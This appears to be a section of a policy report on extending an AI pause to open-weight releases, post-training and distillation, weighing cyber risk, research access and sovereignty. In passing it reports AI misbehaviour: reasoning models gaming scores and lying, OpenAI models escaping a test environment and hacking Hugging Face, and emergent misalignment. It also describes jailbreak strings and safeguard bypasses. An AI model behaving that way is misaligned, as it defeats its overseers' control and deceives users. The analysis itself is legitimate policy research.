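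Trump rejected cooperation soon afterwards. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on 26 September (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). After meeting AI executives on 29 September, he turned down both a slowdown and joint safety work with China (Gillund, *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid*, 2026). His commercial reason appears in KSL's headline, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) contrasted his refusal with the progress made at the summit.

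Trump's objection applies to verification because mutual inspections would require American companies to admit Chinese officials to their data centres. He thinks the United States is far ahead, so he has an obvious reason to refuse. Confidential verification tools might address part of his objection, but they would not make him willing to slow down.

Without an agreement, each country could still watch the other's largest data centres by satellite and recruit informants. Harack and colleagues think these methods reveal the broad scale of a country's investment but are of limited use for learning what its chips compute. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, including hotlines, joint research on verification and advance notice of large training runs. Neither government would have to accept a limit on its models to take these steps, and the two sides could discuss them at the September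 dialogue.

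## What the wider pause would do to the spread of dangerous capability

The main security argument for extending a pause is that a frontier-only pause would let attackers catch up with defenders. It has five premises:

1. Defenders, such as software companies and hospitals, can use closed frontier models that are better than any model attackers can use freely.
2. A frontier-only pause stops the closed models from improving.
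3. Open-weight models keep improving until they match the closed ones.
4. Attackers can use open-weight models in serious attacks.
5. Defenders stay ahead only while their models are better than the attackers' models.

If all of this is true, a pause meant to reduce danger would erode the defenders' advantage. Governments would then need to restrict releases, post-training or distillation to preserve that advantage.

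There is good evidence that attackers can use open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, the Zhipu model that worried the House committees. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards also did little to hinder its tests of the hacking abilities of two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even Saxe, who opposes restrictions, expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models because dedicated teams would monitor and block them (*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, 2026).

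The argument depends on whether defenders need better models than attackers. That is much less clear than how fast open-weight models would catch up, which can mostly be worked out with arithmetic.

### A simple model of catching up

Let F(t) be the capability of the best closed model t months after a pause begins, and O(t) the capability of the best open-weight model. If open-weight models trail by a constant lag of L months, then

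O(t) = F(t − L)

A complete freeze holds the closed frontier at F(0), its level when the pause begins. Open-weight models, which lag by L months, continue through the levels that closed models reached before the pause and reach F(0) after L months. If P is longer than L, a pause of P months therefore ends with P − L months of parity. With a six-month lag, anyone can download a model as good as the best closed one during the last six months of a 12-month pause.

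At parity, attackers have gained only relative to defenders. Their models are no better than they would have been without the pause. Without it, open-weight models would have reached F(6), the level of closed models six months into the period, after 12 months. With the pause, they stop at F(0), the level at the start. For the first six months, attackers have the same models as they would have had without the pause, and after that they have weaker ones.

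The result depends heavily on L, the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag by looking back to the day when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

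Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag equaled 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

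Tests that outsiders cannot study in advance may give a better idea of how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that some developers tune their models to well-known tests.

| Estimate | Lag | Parity during a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months | 9 months |
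| Epoch AI, average for 2026 up to May, general ability | 4 months | 8 months |
| AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months | 5 to 8 months |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, general ability | 6 months | 6 months |
| Barry, hacking | 6 to 7 months | 5 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 2 to 4 months |

Six months is a reasonable working estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking, but tests disagree on whether this lag is longer or shorter than the one in general ability. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's general ability resembled that of a closed model six months older, while its hacking ability resembled that of one only four months older. The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1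 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Defenders with access to a restricted model could therefore have a longer lead than the table shows, but everyone else has only public models.

Assuming a constant lag is also a simplification. Followers might speed up during a pause because they would have a fixed target to copy, or slow down because no better teacher models would appear. If open-weight models improve at s times their earlier pace, they close a lag of L months in L/s months. At one and a half times the earlier pace, a six-month lag disappears in four months.

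### What each restriction would add

The table assumes a complete freeze at the frontier and an initial lag of six months. Nobody has measured the paces, so the table uses guesses to show how the model works.

| Rule added to the freeze | Pace of open-weight progress | Time to parity | Parity during a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full | 6 months | 6 months |
| Release halt | None, if everyone complies | Not during the pause | None |
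| Post-training cap | Half | 12 months | None |
| Distillation ban | Three-quarters | 8 months | 4 months |
| Post-training cap and distillation ban | Three-eighths | 16 months | None |

A release halt has the largest effect because it blocks the last step, the public release of weights. Followers can still train better models and sell access to them, but the public weights stay six months behind. Anyone who later breaks the pause would also start from a weaker model.

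The wider pause would limit the spread of dangerous capability only if it included China. The best open-weight model is Chinese and, by Raschka's measure, about three months ahead of the best American one. If only American developers stopped publishing, the best model available to attackers would stay the same.

A halt also leaves people free to improve the weights they already have, and GLM-5.3 shows how large the improvement can be. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu's statement that "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, whose weights Zhipu published in June. Two months later, post-training had produced a model that Anthropic compared with Claude Mythos Preview. If a release halt had begun in July, another group with enough chips and skill could have attempted the same training on the public GLM-5.2 weights and kept the result for itself.

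**A post-training cap** addresses that weakness, at least for large runs. It would slow followers greatly if other developers depend on post-training as much as Zhipu did. Whether MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP would have stopped GLM-5.3 depends on how much compute Zhipu used. A small fine-tune that only removes safeguards would still be possible.

The cap also binds the leading companies. Under a frontier-only pause, they can continue reinforcement learning, so the closed frontier can still advance. If they kept up a third of their earlier pace this way and the followers kept all of theirs, parity would take nine months instead of six. A cap that stopped the leaders' progress and halved the followers' pace would delay parity to 12 months. It would therefore protect the defenders' lead for three months longer than a frontier-only pause, rather than the six that the table implies.

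A distillation ban would slow followers, but how much is hard to estimate. In the Chinese technology column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro refutes the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, because Moonshot improved it after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. Moonshot attributes the abilities of its predecessor, Kimi K3, to original work on architecture and the training algorithm. Raschka's figures are consistent with this, since Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights appeared, about a month more than K3.1 Pro.

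That is fair evidence that Moonshot can make progress without unlimited access to Claude, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed. If Anthropic's allegations are right, Moonshot had a large store of exchanges with Claude by the end of July and could have used them for K3.1 Pro after the defences improved. A ban would have the same problem at first, since developers could keep training on answers they had already saved.

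Even with all three restrictions, attackers would keep every model they had downloaded before the pause, and they could spend more on running them. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with Claude. Repeated attempts can help when success depends partly on luck, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

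Theft is another way around every rule in the table, because someone who steals a frontier model doesn't have to wait for open-weight developers to catch up. A comment under *What's in a Pause?*, an essay from a 2023 debate on pausing AI, argues that a moratorium, like controls on nuclear weapons, can make the spread of dangerous technology costly and delay it for a long time, but is not a permanent solution. The essay itself lists whether to ban open-sourcing models among the questions negotiators would still have to settle.

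### Why a release halt adds less under a low cap

Under a cap at the frontier, each new open-weight model brings the public closer to the frontier, and a release halt stops this. A low absolute cap already makes it illegal for followers to train such models. If a frontier model needed 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would have to wait about 4.2 years to match it from scratch. Under a cap at the frontier, the wait is six months in the catch-up model. Restrictions on research, such as those in MIRI's draft, should make the wait under a low cap even longer. A release halt would therefore have very little catching up to prevent during a one-year pause with a low cap.

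New models under a low cap would still improve somewhat. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their limit when an agreement takes effect will be more capable than models of that size today, perhaps much more. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At the threefold rate, a developer could match it under the cap after about a year and a half. But people can already download gpt-oss-120B, so a new model of the same quality would not give attackers any new capability.

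The exception is a closed model trained before the cap took effect. Publishing its weights would bring open-weight models level with the frontier for years, so under a low cap it would be enough to halt only the release of such models' weights.

### Whether defenders need better models than attackers

In cybersecurity, much of the value of a better model comes from having it first. A defender uses it to find a flaw in a program, the program's developer repairs the flaw, and users install the update. If users install the update before attackers have a model that can find the same flaw, attackers gain much less from getting one later.

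A frontier-only pause does not shorten this head start unless followers speed up. Before the pause, defenders have L months with each new level of capability before open-weight models reach it. During the pause, they have L months with the best frozen model before open-weight models match it, plus any months the pause continues after that. Meanwhile, there is no stronger model to expose new flaws. If defenders repair a fifth of the remaining flaws every month, 26 per cent remain after six months and 7 per cent after 12. On this view, a freeze helps defenders even though open-weight models catch up.

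Defenders got something like this head start in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August, so the defenders had between four and five months. However, flaws still have to be repaired after they are found, and many organisations install updates late.

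The following months provided a rough test of whether that was long enough. In early October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. He expected more security incidents, but saw this as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October".

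In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view, but admitted being nervous about it and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected an expensive change in how the industry handles software. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because a rise in reported flaws can mean that attackers are finding more of them or that defenders are finding and repairing more.

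A more precise experiment concerned the time between a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla publishes changes to the Firefox browser's code before it ships them in an update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

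Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. But the researchers had first spent over $100,000 on preparation and testing, and a real attacker would also have to get people to visit the page. The researchers spent about the same on Google's Chrome without success, but they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from a better model or better prompts.

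The experiment shows that attackers don't need parity to do damage, because they can use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. It also shows that defenders can improve without better models. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, releasing updates faster, and not publishing several repairs at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. In the recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 combined a flaw revealed by a published repair with one that nobody had disclosed. The researchers reported the undisclosed flaw, and Mozilla repaired it in the next release. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

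Saxe is more confident that defenders have the advantage, because they outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and can check software with AI before releasing it. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation with traditional methods, so it has less to gain from AI. Saxe also notes that AI has been able to help with social engineering (tricking people into giving access) for a few years without transforming how attackers work. None of these advantages depends on a model that keeps improving.

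Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, makes the opposite point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This is a good objection to relying on defenders in general, because the advantages Saxe describes belong mainly to large software companies. But it doesn't support letting the frontier advance, because a hospital that takes a year to replace its old systems is better off if attackers' models stop improving during that year.

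Parity would be more dangerous when an attacker's model is already inside a network and a defender's model is trying to find and remove it. The better model may then win, regardless of which side had it first. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so its tests can't measure how much this matters.

### What defenders gain from open weights

The industry letter of July 2026 claimed that broad access to AI capabilities helps defenders more than attackers. At least one good example supports this claim. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but Papadatos called this overstated.

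Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, and its developer cannot change or withdraw it during an emergency. It may also refuse less often, whereas a closed model that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers may be useless to both. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

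A release halt would leave defenders with GLM-5.3 and the other public models, but they would need permission to use anything better. Programmes like Glasswing can provide access for organisations the developer knows and trusts, but a small software project or a hospital in a poor country is less likely to be included. A halt would harm defenders much less if developers also gave them wide access to closed models.

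Amodei replied to the letter, in the statement Anthropic published, that the opposite seems at least as likely. Amodei's main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Amodei thinks Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for developing Covid-19 vaccines, showed that defence would take years even in the best case.

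If that is right, a six-month head start helps defenders far less in biology than in software. A company can repair a browser in days, but nobody can develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine in that time, and defenders may not know which virus to prepare for. Having a slightly better model than the attackers would hardly help them.

In biology, the value of a release halt depends on whether the frozen frontier models are already dangerous. If they aren't, a frontier-only pause also keeps open-weight models below the dangerous level, and a halt adds little. If they are, open-weight releases would give everyone that capability within about six months under a frontier-only pause, and a halt would be the most valuable part of an extended pause. Finding out would require tests of how much the models help untrained people, ideally before governments chose the rules. The cyber evidence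 of 2026 doesn't settle the question, because fixing software is much easier than protecting people.

### Unwanted effects

If governments announced a release halt months before it began, developers with unpublished models would have a reason to release them before the deadline. Zhipu delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. Zhipu announced the model on 14 August and published the weights before the end of the month. A developer facing a legal deadline might skip even a short delay like this one.

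A large enough rush to release models before the halt could make the halt worse than no halt. In the simple model, without a halt, the gap between closed and open-weight models shrinks from six months to zero over the first half of a year's pause and stays there, averaging 1.5 months over the year. A halt without a rush keeps the gap at six months. If the rush cut the gap to three months, the halt would keep it at three, still twice the average without a halt. But if a leading company published the weights of its best model on the last day before the halt, there would be no gap for the whole year.

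A single government with emergency powers could announce a halt that takes effect the same day and settle the details later. This would be difficult for a treaty that many countries negotiate in public, but the main parties could agree on a temporary standstill first.

A halt might also lead developers to share weights privately with favoured customers, who could pass them on. Fewer people would get the model than after a public release, but they might include the most determined attackers. Defenders would also learn less, because they could not study a model they did not know existed. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the weights appeared, and Anthropic and Epoch AI could study GLM-5.3 because anyone could download it.

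Stealing closed weights would become more rewarding. Normally, someone who steals the best closed model has an advantage for about six months, until an equally good model is freely available. A release halt would extend that advantage through the whole pause, and a low absolute cap could make it last for years. Governments that adopted either rule would need to require much stronger security for closed weights at the same time. Anthropic's reason for delaying its next pretraining run, to better protect the weights, would apply to every company with a frontier model.

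A halt on releases would have little effect on state programmes that publish nothing. Amodei argued in July that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry. The estimates of lag don't include such a model, because they are based on models that outsiders can test. Public Chinese releases at least show other countries the minimum that Chinese developers can do. If a halt ended those releases, foreign governments would have to rely more on intelligence and inspections to find out whether the secret programmes had stopped too.

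## Objections from open-source developers and researchers

Extending a pause to open-weight releases and post-training would bind many people who will never train a frontier model. University researchers, small companies and countries without a leading AI developer depend on weights that others publish. They object that a release halt or a post-training cap would make them give up their independence, and sometimes their research, to control a danger they did not create.

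### Concentration and regulatory capture

If nobody may publish the weights of strong models, anyone who wants to use one has to rent it from one of the few companies that own them. The industry letter that Microsoft published in July warns that relying on so few providers reduces competition and that a failure at any one of them could do widespread damage. Axios reports that critics including the Trump adviser David Sacks see a danger of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the largest companies from their competitors.

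Jake Gold, a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, describes how this might happen in *An open letter to Dario* (2026). He thinks only the leading labs understand frontier models well enough to help write detailed rules. Each incident would then add a rule, and no rule would ever be removed. Big companies can afford the lawyers needed to follow them all, but a start-up may not be able to.

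In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants government regulation with real penalties, yet he too finds that Amodei's proposals for pacing the frontier all benefit Anthropic.

The usual answer is to regulate only the most capable models and to apply the same rules to closed ones. Anthropic proposes this for safety tests, and Amodei adds that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal". Regardless of his motives, equal rules can still favour closed developers, who can rely on filters to pass a test. A halt on open-weight releases favours them even more, since a company that never planned to publish its weights loses nothing. Pausing frontier training at the same time restores some balance, because closed companies can then no longer train larger models while the halt protects them.

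How much a pause concentrates the market depends on where the cap is set. Under a cap at the frontier, other developers could still lawfully train models as strong as the leaders' and sell access to them. Customers could not run the best models themselves, but they would have a growing choice of suppliers. Under a low absolute cap, no newcomer could lawfully train a rival, and the owners of the strongest existing models might share the market for years. Governments would then need to regulate them somewhat like electricity networks, with published prices and a duty to serve every lawful customer. The objection is right about a low cap without such duties and about a ban on all releases. It is weaker against a halt that covers only the strongest models while the frontier is not advancing.

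A pause also concentrates power in governments. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse parts of their draft treaty, which centralises chips and tracks researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company builds superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people will control it. That is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doesn't would see little justification for the new surveillance powers.

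### How much research depends on open weights

Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Interpretability researchers record and alter the activity inside a model while it runs. Robustness researchers can use the weights to calculate which small change to a prompt will defeat a safeguard. Others fine-tune a model to behave badly, then test whether their methods detect or correct the behavior.

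Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, identified the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6 per cent used at least one open-weight language model, and 47.8 per cent used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Many used both. The median open-weight model had 8 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the size of Kimi K2.5. The figures cover all language research, so they are only a rough guide to safety work.

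In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles from across science and found that 44 per cent of the 2026 papers that used a single family of models chose an open-weight one. Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek drove the recent growth, while use of Meta's Llama and the French Mistral models fell. A halt that included China would therefore stop new releases of the models that researchers have lately been turning to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

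A cap on post-training would affect academics much less. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compiled the hardware reported in papers from three leading natural language processing conferences. In 2025 the median paper's largest setup had a theoretical speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, the same as four of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The table shows how long this setup and some larger ones, running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, would take to reach the two thresholds in MIRI's draft.

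| Hardware | Time to 10²² FLOP (reporting) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (post-training cap) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 A100s (median paper) | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 8 A100s | 3.8 months | 3.2 years |
| 8 H100s | 37 days | 1 year |
| 64 H100s | 4.6 days | 46 days |

Research projects rarely last long enough for such hardware to reach the cap. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a median project length of 123 days in its survey. Four A100s training nonstop for that long would do about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the reporting threshold.

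The published figures probably understate what researchers use. Only about half of the 2025 papers gave both the type and the number of their chips. Hao and colleagues compared some papers with their authors' own accounts and found that 46 per cent of these authors had used more chips than their papers stated. Even so, the median setup would have to be about 19 times faster to reach the post-training cap in 123 days.

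A pause could restrict larger research projects. In 2025, 11.7 per cent of the papers that gave a chip count reported using nine or more. About 13 per cent of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined dealt with pretraining, which can be far more expensive. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models, so researchers can trace a model's behaviour back to its data. OLMo 2's largest version has 32 billion weights and was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's general cap would forbid a successor of the same size.

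The hardware rules would also affect universities. Sixteen H100s have the same theoretical speed as about 51 A100s, and a campus-wide cluster can easily be larger than that. The university would have to declare the cluster and admit inspectors even if every job on it was small.

The restrictions on research could do more damage than the FLOP limits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the compute they need. Once the treaty's agency classifies such work as prohibited, governments must also stop people from publishing or teaching it. In Hao and colleagues' sample, 47.4 per cent of papers mainly proposed new algorithms. Most of these would probably not have a significant enough effect to be covered, but researchers might need a ruling to be sure.

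All alignment research would need an exception like the one the draft allows for safety evaluations, with quick decisions and a right of appeal. Researchers would still have every existing open model. A release halt that exempted models of around 8 billion weights would not affect most published work, at least at first. The research objection still holds mainly for large open pretraining projects, new training methods and the study of the strongest models.

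### Supervised access instead of weights

A release halt could still let researchers work on closed models under supervision. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, a closed model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave some hostile and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They discovered it without access to GPT-4o's weights. But they also found the effect in an open Qwen model, and later researchers used open models to look for its cause inside the network, which outsiders could not have done without the weights.

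Researchers can also lose access to a hosted model. In Dong and colleagues' audit, 71.6 per cent of the papers with closed models used at least one version that its provider had shut down or scheduled for retirement by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from the three large providers was gone, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. Dong and colleagues also cite Angermeir and colleagues, who could not fully reproduce any of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models.

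A pause might ease this a little, since companies that release fewer new models have less reason to retire old ones. A rule could also require them to keep retired versions running for researchers. Dong and colleagues found that only 14 per cent of mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so researchers would also have to report versions more precisely.

Outside testers have had uneven access to frontier models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) describes inconsistent reporting of what testers received and proposes standard levels of access. It leaves the tools that would make deeper access cheaper and more secure to future work.

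Amodei has promised more than occasional tests, and in September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, ongoing access like that of its employees. Karpf doubts that the evaluators would remain independent. If they earn a fifth of what the employees they work beside earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if Anthropic's investors pay them more, he sees that as another form of dependence on the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before its collapse. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal authority.

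Project Glasswing, which The Next Web cites as an example of Anthropic's gated alternative to open weights, is a better precedent for supervised access. Its members found thousands of flaws, but these were in other software rather than Anthropic's model, and Anthropic had good reason to welcome the results. A researcher trying to show that a company's safety method fails needs access that the company cannot refuse. Under a pause, the treaty's agency could choose the researchers, pay them and run the servers. Until such a service exists, supervised access is only a partial substitute for weights.

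### Belrose's warning about alignment research

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the best-known argument that a pause would harm safety work. In 2023 she wrote that researchers learn to align models by trying ideas and correcting what goes wrong. She argued that a pause would limit them to testing on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and, in her view, mostly produced theories that later proved irrelevant.

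Stronger models did reveal problems that researchers could barely have studied in GPT-4, so one part of this argument has held up. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, note that reasoning models in particular exploit unintended ways to score well and lie to their users. A more serious example came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment.

Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, and she thought alignment research had made great progress. The same incidents have since made that view less plausible, because companies used the methods she praised and still lost control of their models in tests. Supporters of a pause can also reply that researchers needed to study these dangers only because developers had created them.

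The argument that researchers need newer models is a weaker objection to a frontier-only pause than it was in 2023. They now have many models stronger than GPT-4, some with open weights, and nobody has solved the problems those models already show. Researchers could do several years of useful work on these models before a lack of newer ones became the main obstacle.

This objection applies more directly to a cap on post-training. Belrose called alignment and capabilities "almost inseparable", and the main method for making models follow instructions is a form of post-training. These runs can be small, however. OpenAI reported that the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's proposed treaty would not require a report for a run of that size. The treaty would cause difficulties for methods that work only at the scale of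 modern reinforcement learning, or that are not yet on its list of approved techniques.

Belrose also warned that hardware would keep improving during a pause, so capabilities might jump when it ended. This worry concerns long pauses, because if chip performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it would rise 16-fold in ten years but only about 1.3-fold in one. MIRI's draft addresses this by restricting research into better AI chips and allowing limits on how many chips factories produce. Belrose doubted that the major powers would agree to any of this, and so far they have not.

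### Flaws that outsiders find

Supporters of open weights also argue that publishing a model makes it safer, because more people can look for its flaws. The July letter compares this to open-source software, whose code many programmers can examine. It warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) agrees that open weights make it easier for researchers to find flaws. Its November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), adds that closed developers often adopt safety methods that others developed on open models.

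A 2023 discovery shows both the benefit of open weights and its limits. Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, a family of small open models, to calculate strings of text that made the models ignore their safeguards. Some of these strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. OpenAI could respond for every customer at once because ChatGPT runs on its servers. Vicuna's developers could publish a better version, but as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, nobody can ensure that every existing copy of a model gets a safety update.

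The comparison with software also fails because some users of a model don't want its flaws repaired. A hospital has a reason to install an update that fixes its database, since it is the likely victim of an attack, but someone who uses a model to plan an attack prefers the version whose safeguards fail. After a flaw is found, the developer usually has to train the model again rather than correct a line of code, and the new safeguards may be as easy to remove as the old ones.

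*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, stresses that safety depends as much on the whole system around a model as on the model itself. That is a good reason to build open tools for filtering and monitoring, and honest companies will use them. These tools help less against misuse, because an attacker with the weights controls the whole system and can leave the tools out.

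Inspecting open models produces knowledge that remains useful for later models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open model must include malicious fine-tuning. Independent researchers can test this only with access to the weights or something close to it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that private companies have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for frontier open models, which makes public research more important. Much of this research can use models that are already public. The case for releasing a new, stronger model so that outsiders can inspect it is weak, because they may find the danger only after attackers have copies.

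### Countries and companies without a frontier model

Many users value open weights because nobody can take them away. Users who depend on a foreign supplier can lose access, as happened in June 2026, when Anthropic responded to an American export order by switching off two models for every customer. A hospital in Germany or a bank in Brazil that had built its work on those models would have had to wait nearly three weeks, while one with its own copy of an open model could have carried on.

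Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya says open models remain important for uses including the analysis of sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing. It finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thinks restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

There is little direct evidence of open-weight AI's economic benefits. Özcan and colleagues found few studies on the subject and had to reason from related fields. They cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent of global GDP in the long run. They also report that the number of open generative AI projects on GitHub almost doubled in 2024, with many new contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

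Open weights are not equally accessible to everyone, because someone has to own the chips to run them. At one byte per weight, a model with 8 billion weights fits on a good gaming card, but a trillion-weight model needs at least 13 H100s. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Dong and colleagues found that richer countries had a larger share of research papers with open-weight language models. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with a GDP per person 20 to 33 per cent higher. The use of closed models had the weakest link with wealth, probably because a researcher can pay for a few requests without buying hardware. Among the 20 countries and regions that published most, Brazil had the lowest share of papers with open-weight models, at 23 per cent.

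These are correlations, and they describe researchers rather than businesses, but they suggest that a halt on the largest models would hurt the poorest users less than its critics imply. These users can seldom run such models themselves, though they gain when several companies host the same open model and compete on price. Middle-sized and rich countries that own data centres but have no frontier developer would lose more.

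A treaty could offer those countries guaranteed access to hosted models, and Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining. But the United States and China would each have a veto on the treaty's council, and they are the two governments most able to withdraw that access. Their guarantee would be worth less to those countries than model weights stored on their own servers.

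A stronger offer would place copies of closed models in secure data centres in several member countries, under the control of local operators. A foreign company could not switch these copies off, and the weights would still not be public. Each extra site would give thieves another target, so there could be only a few. Without an arrangement like this, the sovereignty objection largely stands, and countries that take it seriously have a good reason to stay outside the pause.

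### Gold's proposal to require open weights

Gold's letter, published on 12 September, proposes the reverse of a release halt. A law would require companies to release the weights of any AI model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights at launch, and OpenAI would have to do the same with Astra. Internal and research models would be exempt, and governments could still access unreleased models. Gold argues that this law would slow the leading companies, unlike evaluators or compute thresholds, and that there is "nothing in it to game or dodge".

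The letter does not explain the economics, but its premise seems to be that companies invest in frontier models because they can sell them exclusively. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $500 million a month, of which $300 million remains after running costs. The developer recovers its investment in a little over three months. If it has to publish the weights on the first day, cloud companies can sell the same model without having paid to develop it. If the developer keeps half of the sales and competition cuts its margin from 60 to 15 per cent, it earns $37.5 million a month and needs about 27 months to recover its investment. Newer models would probably have replaced this one by then.

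The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is the one Dean Ball had in mind when he called open-weight models decelerationist. Moonshot and Zhipu publish their weights and keep training, but they follow the frontier at lower cost and have fewer chips than the American leaders, so their record doesn't show whether anyone would pay to lead under Gold's rule. Companies that earn their money from chips or cloud services might, since free models increase demand for what they sell. The rule would hardly affect a government that wanted a military advantage.

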